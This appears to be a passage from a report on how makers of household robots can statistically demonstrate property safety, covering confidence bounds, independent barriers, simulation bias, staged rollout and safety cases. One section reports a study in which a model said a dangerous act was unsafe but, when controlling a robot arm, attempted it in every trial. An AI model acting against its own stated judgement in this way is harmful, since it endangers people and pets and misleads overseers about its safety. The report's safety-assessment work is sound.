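If a robot breaks something with probability *p* in each chore, and the chores are independent, the chance of *n* chores without a breakage is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest breakage rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version for small medical trials. The approximation is the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect.

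A robot that does 20 chores a day does 7,300 a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that it breaks at most one thing a year, the maker needs 21,900 chores (3 × 7,300) without a breakage. If each takes five minutes, ten robots working eight hours a day would need about 23 days. At $100 per supervised chore, the figure used in the section on safety rules, the test would cost about $2.2 million.

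If the robot does two chores a day, as in some earlier examples, 2,190 chores without damage would be enough. The number needed depends on how often the robot works, so the maker also has to state how many chores it does a day.

One breakage raises the requirement considerably. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a set of statistics notes, gives the numbers that replace the 3:

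| Breakages during the test | Multiplier | Total chores needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 21,900 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 34,600 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 56,600 |

After one breakage, the maker needs about 12,700 more breakage-free chores with the same policy. If it retrains the policy to fix the problem, the count starts again because the policy is new.

The maker should choose the length of the test before it begins. Suppose it plans 21,900 chores but extends the test to 34,600 if something breaks. A robot exactly at the tolerable limit would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and further extensions would raise that figure. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem, but the maker has to choose one in advance.

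Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good robots. A robot that breaks something once every two years on average has a 22 percent chance of completing 21,900 chores without a breakage. A longer test that allows some breakages is fairer, and makers can run one cheaply in customers' homes, as described below.

### Why testing can't rule out fires

With 1,000 robots, 30,000 robot-years would take 30 years. If one robot caused a serious fire, the requirement would rise to 47,400.

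Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were about as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Their calculation gives a developer no credit for what it knew before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that knowledge through a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which makes the least favourable assumption that still fits what the developer knows. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that their robot causes at most one fire per 100,000 robot-years. The least favourable assumption puts the remaining 10 percent just above the tolerable rate of one per 10,000. After 3,000 robot-years without a fire, their confidence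 that the robot meets the limit is

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-0.03}}{0.9\,e^{-0.03}+0.1\,e^{-0.3}}\approx 0.92$$

Three thousand robot-years have raised confidence by only two percentage points, so most of it has to come from the robot's design. A researcher behind this approach agrees in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

### Limits that work even when the policy fails

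A model may correctly say in chat that a heater should not go against a sofa, but that is not evidence that it will control a robot safely. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports tests involving dangers to people and pets, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model explained the danger in text, but when it controlled a robot arm, it attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other attempts failed because the arm was clumsy, not because the model was cautious, so a better robot would probably have done more harm.

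*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends barriers that don't rely on the learned policy, such as mechanical limits, separately enforced caps on speed or force, and safety-rated stops. It also proposes reporting the share of critical hazards that have such a barrier. A robot with barriers against four of its five critical hazards would score 80 percent. The score doesn't measure how well the barriers work, so each barrier needs its own test. The checks below are a proposal.

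| Limit | How to check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed caps | Press the hand and elbow against a force gauge in many positions, while commanding more than the cap allows | A gentle push that topples a vase |
| No-go zones | Fill a zone with foam dummies and command the robot to enter it, including with a broom in its hand | A cord that leads out of the zone |
| Ban on heat sources | Present unplugged heaters, irons and heat guns in dim light and partly covered | An appliance that the robot doesn't recognise |
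| Automatic water shut-off | Open the tap, then cut the robot's power and Wi-Fi | A leak after the valve, such as a loose hose |

Force caps mainly prevent crushing. A push of about 2.5 newtons, 20 cm above the table, will topple a 1 kg vase with a base 10 cm wide. Lifting a 1 kg pan takes about 10 newtons, so a cap that lets the robot lift the pan won't stop it from knocking over the vase. If the maker sets the grip limit too low, the robot will drop things. In one set of simulated runs that Kim and colleagues labelled, 34 of 39 drops came from an unstable grasp.

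A no-go zone needs a margin. An arm moving at 25 cm per second travels 5 cm if the system takes a fifth of a second to react, then about 3 cm more while braking at 1 m/s². If the robot's map can also be wrong by 5 cm, the system has to trigger a stop when the arm is at least 13 cm from the cabinet.

The water valve should work without any signal from the robot. At 6 litres a minute, a valve that closes after three minutes releases 18 litres, which fits in the 30-litre sink from the flood example even with the plug in.

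For heat sources, a limit can turn an impossible test into a practical one. Suppose the robot comes within reach of a heater once a week. A separate detector tells it to keep away, but misses a fraction *m* of heaters. When that happens, the policy pushes the heater somewhere dangerous with probability *q*. The number of dangerous pushes per robot-year is then

$$52 \times m \times q$$

If *m* is 1 in 520 and *q* is 1 in 1,000, the result is one per 10,000 robot-years. By the rule of three, the maker can support the first figure by showing the detector 1,560 heaters without a miss. It can support the second by running 3,000 trials with the detector off, if the robot never moves an unplugged heater. A laboratory with several robots could run these 4,560 trials in a few weeks.

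This calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but in a dark room the same poor image could mislead both the detector and the policy. If *q* rose to 1 in 10 whenever the detector missed a heater, the rate would be one per 100 robot-years. So the maker should repeat the second test in scenes where the detector performs worst.

A heat ban also rules out useful chores, such as cooking and ironing, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for now. When Balaji and colleagues tested a general-purpose model on lighting a fire in simulation, it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts but damaged something every time it succeeded. The ban doesn't address battery faults, which require a separate cut-off circuit and the tests in existing electrical standards.

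A robot can cause damage by stopping. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that a robot that abandons a chore may still be holding a full container, which it has to put down safely. The maker should therefore test every limit with the robot's hands full as well as empty.

### Choosing the homes and the objects

Testing 21,900 chores in one kitchen would show very little about other kitchens. Chores in the same home also resemble each other, so each one adds less information than a chore somewhere new. If the test has *m* chores per home and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, the number of effectively independent chores is roughly

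$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Even when *ρ* is only 0.01, running 21,900 chores in ten homes gives about as much evidence as 960 independent chores, while running the same number across 219 homes gives about as much as 11,000. Jobs in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, are also dependent, because each starts from the state the previous job left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating a whole run as one observation or adjusting for the dependence.

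The rule of three applies to homes too. If the robot has no serious recurring problem in any of 60 randomly chosen homes, up to 5 percent of all such homes could still have one. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. A hundred attempts with the same vase show little about how the robot will handle other objects.

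Ideally, the maker would test the robot in homes chosen at random from its waiting list, within the area where it plans to sell, using the belongings already there. Volunteers with tidy houses are easier to recruit, but testing in their homes makes the robot look better than it is.

A random sample may contain few dangerous arrangements, so the maker should add some deliberately. Tsai and colleagues describe a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp can pull the pitcher off the table without touching it. They suggest testing the robot twice with the same request and the same object positions, changing only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. If the robot moves the lamp the same way both times, it has not taken the cord into account.

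Another of their tests checks whether the robot remembers what it used a cloth for. The robot wipes up washable paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later has to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean but may still hold paint, so the robot needs to check it or take another one. This test is a useful addition for property damage because a test that resets the room after every chore would never reveal the stain. The results of these deliberate tests belong in a separate column, since they don't measure how often a robot fails in ordinary use.

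### How far simulation can replace real trials

Recent simulators are often good at showing which policy is better. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real tasks and found a correlation of 0.96. *X2Real* (2026) found the same correlation for general tasks, but the correlation fell to 0.74 when the comparison included precision tasks. One policy put glasses on a shelf in 70 percent of real attempts but never in simulation.

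A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated rate is right. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), policies succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot pushed it out of place more easily. This kind of error matters for disturbance. The bias went the other way in *DREAM* (2026), where success was usually 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than on the real robot.

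The choice of simulator also matters. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.24 between a standard simulator's results for routing a rope and real results. A maker should be especially careful about relying on simulated tests with similar objects, such as lamp cords.

All these results concern success. For damage, the most relevant comparison is by Peng and colleagues. Their simulator correctly ranked three policies by how often they finished safely, with a correlation of 0.88, but it was practically useless for predicting how often they behaved unsafely. Twelve pairs of results are too few to confirm this difference, because reliably distinguishing two correlations takes several hundred, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*.

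Badithela and colleagues offer a way to use a biased simulator without trusting it. They run the same *n* scenes in reality and in simulation, measure the average difference, and use it to correct a much larger set of *N* simulated scenes:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Here *Y* is a real result and *f* is a simulated one. Suppose a robot clears the table without disturbing anything in 70 of 100 real attempts and in 80 of the matching simulated ones. If it succeeds in 82 percent of 10,000 further simulations, the corrected estimate is 72 percent. In tests, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent, but it gives no reduction if simulated and real results are unrelated.

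Simulated chores therefore shouldn't count towards the 21,900. Simulation is still useful for finding dangerous scenes to recreate with real objects, and for rejecting bad versions of the policy early.

### Separate scores for the policy and the operator

Makers need to score chores done with remote help separately, because careful operators can make the policy look safer than it is (see the section on recorded incidents). Suppose the policy does 700 chores and breaks seven things, while remote operators do 300 difficult chores and break nothing. The combined rate is 0.7 percent, but the policy's own rate is 1 percent. That rate would probably be higher if the policy had to do the difficult chores too.

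Suppose operators step in 20 times during 21,900 chores and nothing breaks. If every rescue prevented a breakage, the upper limit for the policy without operators is nearly ten breakages a year instead of one. Kalra and Paddock report that developers of self-driving cars analyse such cases afterwards to judge what the car would have done by itself. A robot maker could do the same in simulation, but should count a rescue as a breakage whenever the result is unclear.

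### Releasing the robot in stages

It makes little sense to spend $2.2 million on supervised chores in order to prevent $50 breakages. A maker can collect much of that evidence in customers' homes, as long as it pays for whatever the robot breaks and keeps the robot away from anything that could cause a large loss. These stages are a proposal:

| Stage | Where | Permitted chores | Condition for moving on |
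|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 test homes, with a tester present | All planned chores | 2,200 chores without a breakage, and every limit passes its check |
| 2 | 100 customers' homes, with an adult present | Chores without running water | At most 16 breakages in three months, and no serious loss |
| 3 | 1,000 homes | The same chores unattended, and sink chores with an adult present | One year without a flood or fire |
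| 4 | General sale | Chores that passed stage 3 | Continued reporting |

The first stage would cost about $220,000 and show that the robot breaks at most about ten things a year. The second provides 25 robot-years of testing. With 16 breakages, the upper limit is 24.3 breakages, or just under one per robot per year. A robot that breaks something every two years would pass about 87 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent in the test that allowed no breakages. Even if each robot broke ten things a year, compensation for the second stage would be about $12,500.

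Customers can agree to this, but their neighbours can't, which is why sink chores come later and only with someone at home.

No stage proves that fires are rare enough. After 1,000 robot-years without a fire, the true rate could still be three per 1,000. Starting with a small fleet limits the damage if the maker is wrong. At the rate estimated for the recalled vacuum batteries, stage 3 would produce about one fire, while 10,000 robots would produce ten a year. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for cars, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer expands the fleet only as safe driving justifies more confidence.

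The breakage counts are reliable only if customers report breakages to the maker. If they report half of them, 16 reports mean 32 breakages and the robot should fail. Paying promptly, with no more proof than a photograph, gives customers a reason to report. The maker can also ask some households to photograph their shelves every week, then compare changes in the photographs with the breakages those households reported.

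### Testing again after an update

According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a new camera, new firmware or an updated control policy can invalidate earlier evidence and reopen a hazard that had been considered resolved. *Physical AI* notes that even changing how often the robot chooses a movement creates a different system to evaluate.

The easiest check is to run the new version on saved scenes from past failures and near misses. In the flood example, an update raised the robot's chance of ignoring the tap from 2 to 25 percent. Running that scene 20 times would have had a 98 percent chance of producing at least two failures, so the maker could have caught the fault in an afternoon.

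Smaller changes are harder to detect. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per version. Measuring how far objects moved, instead of recording only whether the robot passed, can reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential test that uses graded scores of this kind. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives an example in which such scores cut the number of trials from 80 to 18.

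Saved scenes can't reveal new kinds of mistakes, so the maker should also try a retrained policy in a small group of homes before releasing it to everyone else. With 1,000 robots, the maker collects 25 robot-years in about nine days, which is fast enough for monthly updates. With 100 robots, that takes three months, so the maker should update the policy less often. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait for this trial, and the maker can usually deliver them without retraining the policy.

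### A model evidence file

The maker can organise all this as a safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* suggests Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the argument and evidence for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers ready-made patterns. A table is enough for a short version.

The file below is a proposal for an invented robot, with invented results. Its main claim is that version 3.2 of the robot, which weighs 30 kg and has two arms, poses little enough risk to property to enter stage 3. In that stage, it would clear tables, load dishwashers and tidy toys unattended in 1,000 homes, at up to 20 chores a day. It would not yet do sink chores.

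| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy breaks at most one thing a year | 14 breakages in 25 robot-years without remote help; upper limit 0.88 a year | Volunteers' homes may be tidier than average |
| The robot won't push a heater into danger | The detector found all 1,600 test appliances; with it off, the robot moved none of 3,000 | Nearly all tests took place in good light |
| The battery won't set fire to the home | Outside laboratory reports on cells and charger; the cut-off worked on all 50 robots tested | 25 robot-years without a fire prove very little |
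| The robot can't leave a tap running | A written rule blocked all 500 commands to open one | The robot could still dislodge a dishwasher hose |
| It can stop without dropping its load | 200 emergency stops with a tray of glasses, no drops | The true rate could be 1.5 percent per stop |
| Remote operators are careful too | Two breakages in four robot-years; upper limit 1.6 a year | Too little data to support a limit of one a year |

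The full file would also contain:

- the software version and a list of the hardware it covers
- the test plan, dated before the tests began
- every failed attempt and rescue, with video
- the engineer responsible for each claim
- the changes that would reopen each claim, such as a new battery supplier.

A reviewer should send this file back because the maker calculated the heater risk by multiplying two small chances that may both rise in the dark, and people use heaters on winter evenings. The robot would still score 100 percent on the measure described earlier, because it has a separate barrier against each of its serious hazards. The maker should repeat the heater tests in dim light, and either turn off remote help in stage 3 or collect more data on it. The breakage claim is good enough, because the remaining uncertainty concerns cheap losses that the maker has promised to pay for.

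### Cost, cheating and unfamiliar homes

A file like this is expensive for a small company. If the first stage costs $220,000 and the heater tests another $50,000, the total is about 1.4 percent of revenue for a maker that sells 1,000 robots at $20,000 each, but 13.5 percent for one that sells 100. Small makers could share test homes, buy a detector that another laboratory has already tested, or start with fewer chores. An exemption from repeated breakage tests, discussed in the section on safety rules, would also help.

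Makers could also cheat, or train the robot on the test. If they know which vases the test uses, they can train the robot to avoid those vases. An outside tester should keep its test objects secret, replace them regularly, and buy the robot from a shop to avoid getting a specially prepared one. In stage 2, a maker could hide breakages by quietly compensating customers, so the reviewer should check the file against the company's compensation payments.

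Homes that differ from the test homes are harder to deal with. The statistical bounds in *Physical AI* don't cover changed conditions, and no sample of Californian apartments can show how a robot will behave around a paraffin heater in a Japanese one. The maker can reduce the problem by claiming less, for example by selling only where it has tested, starting again at stage 2 in each new country, and making the robot ask for help in rooms that look too unfamiliar. Some risk will remain, which is another reason to test the limits separately from the policy.

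### Who should check the file

The maker shouldn't make the final decision about whether the evidence is enough, because it loses money every week that the robot isn't on sale. An outside test laboratory with experience in both robotics and statistics should check the maker's evidence, repeat a sample of the tests and add some test scenes of its own. If the maker pays the laboratory, the fee should be the same whether the robot passes or fails.

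A liability insurer should review the evidence on fire and water damage, since it would pay for those losses and can make cover depend on the results. It has less reason to care about broken glasses. Consumer organisations are better placed to test for those, because they already buy and compare household appliances. They could have competing robots do the same few hundred chores and publish how many things each one broke.

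The public version of the file should contain the results, the weaknesses and the number of chores each claim is based on. The maker can keep its code and customers' videos private, but the laboratory needs access to both.
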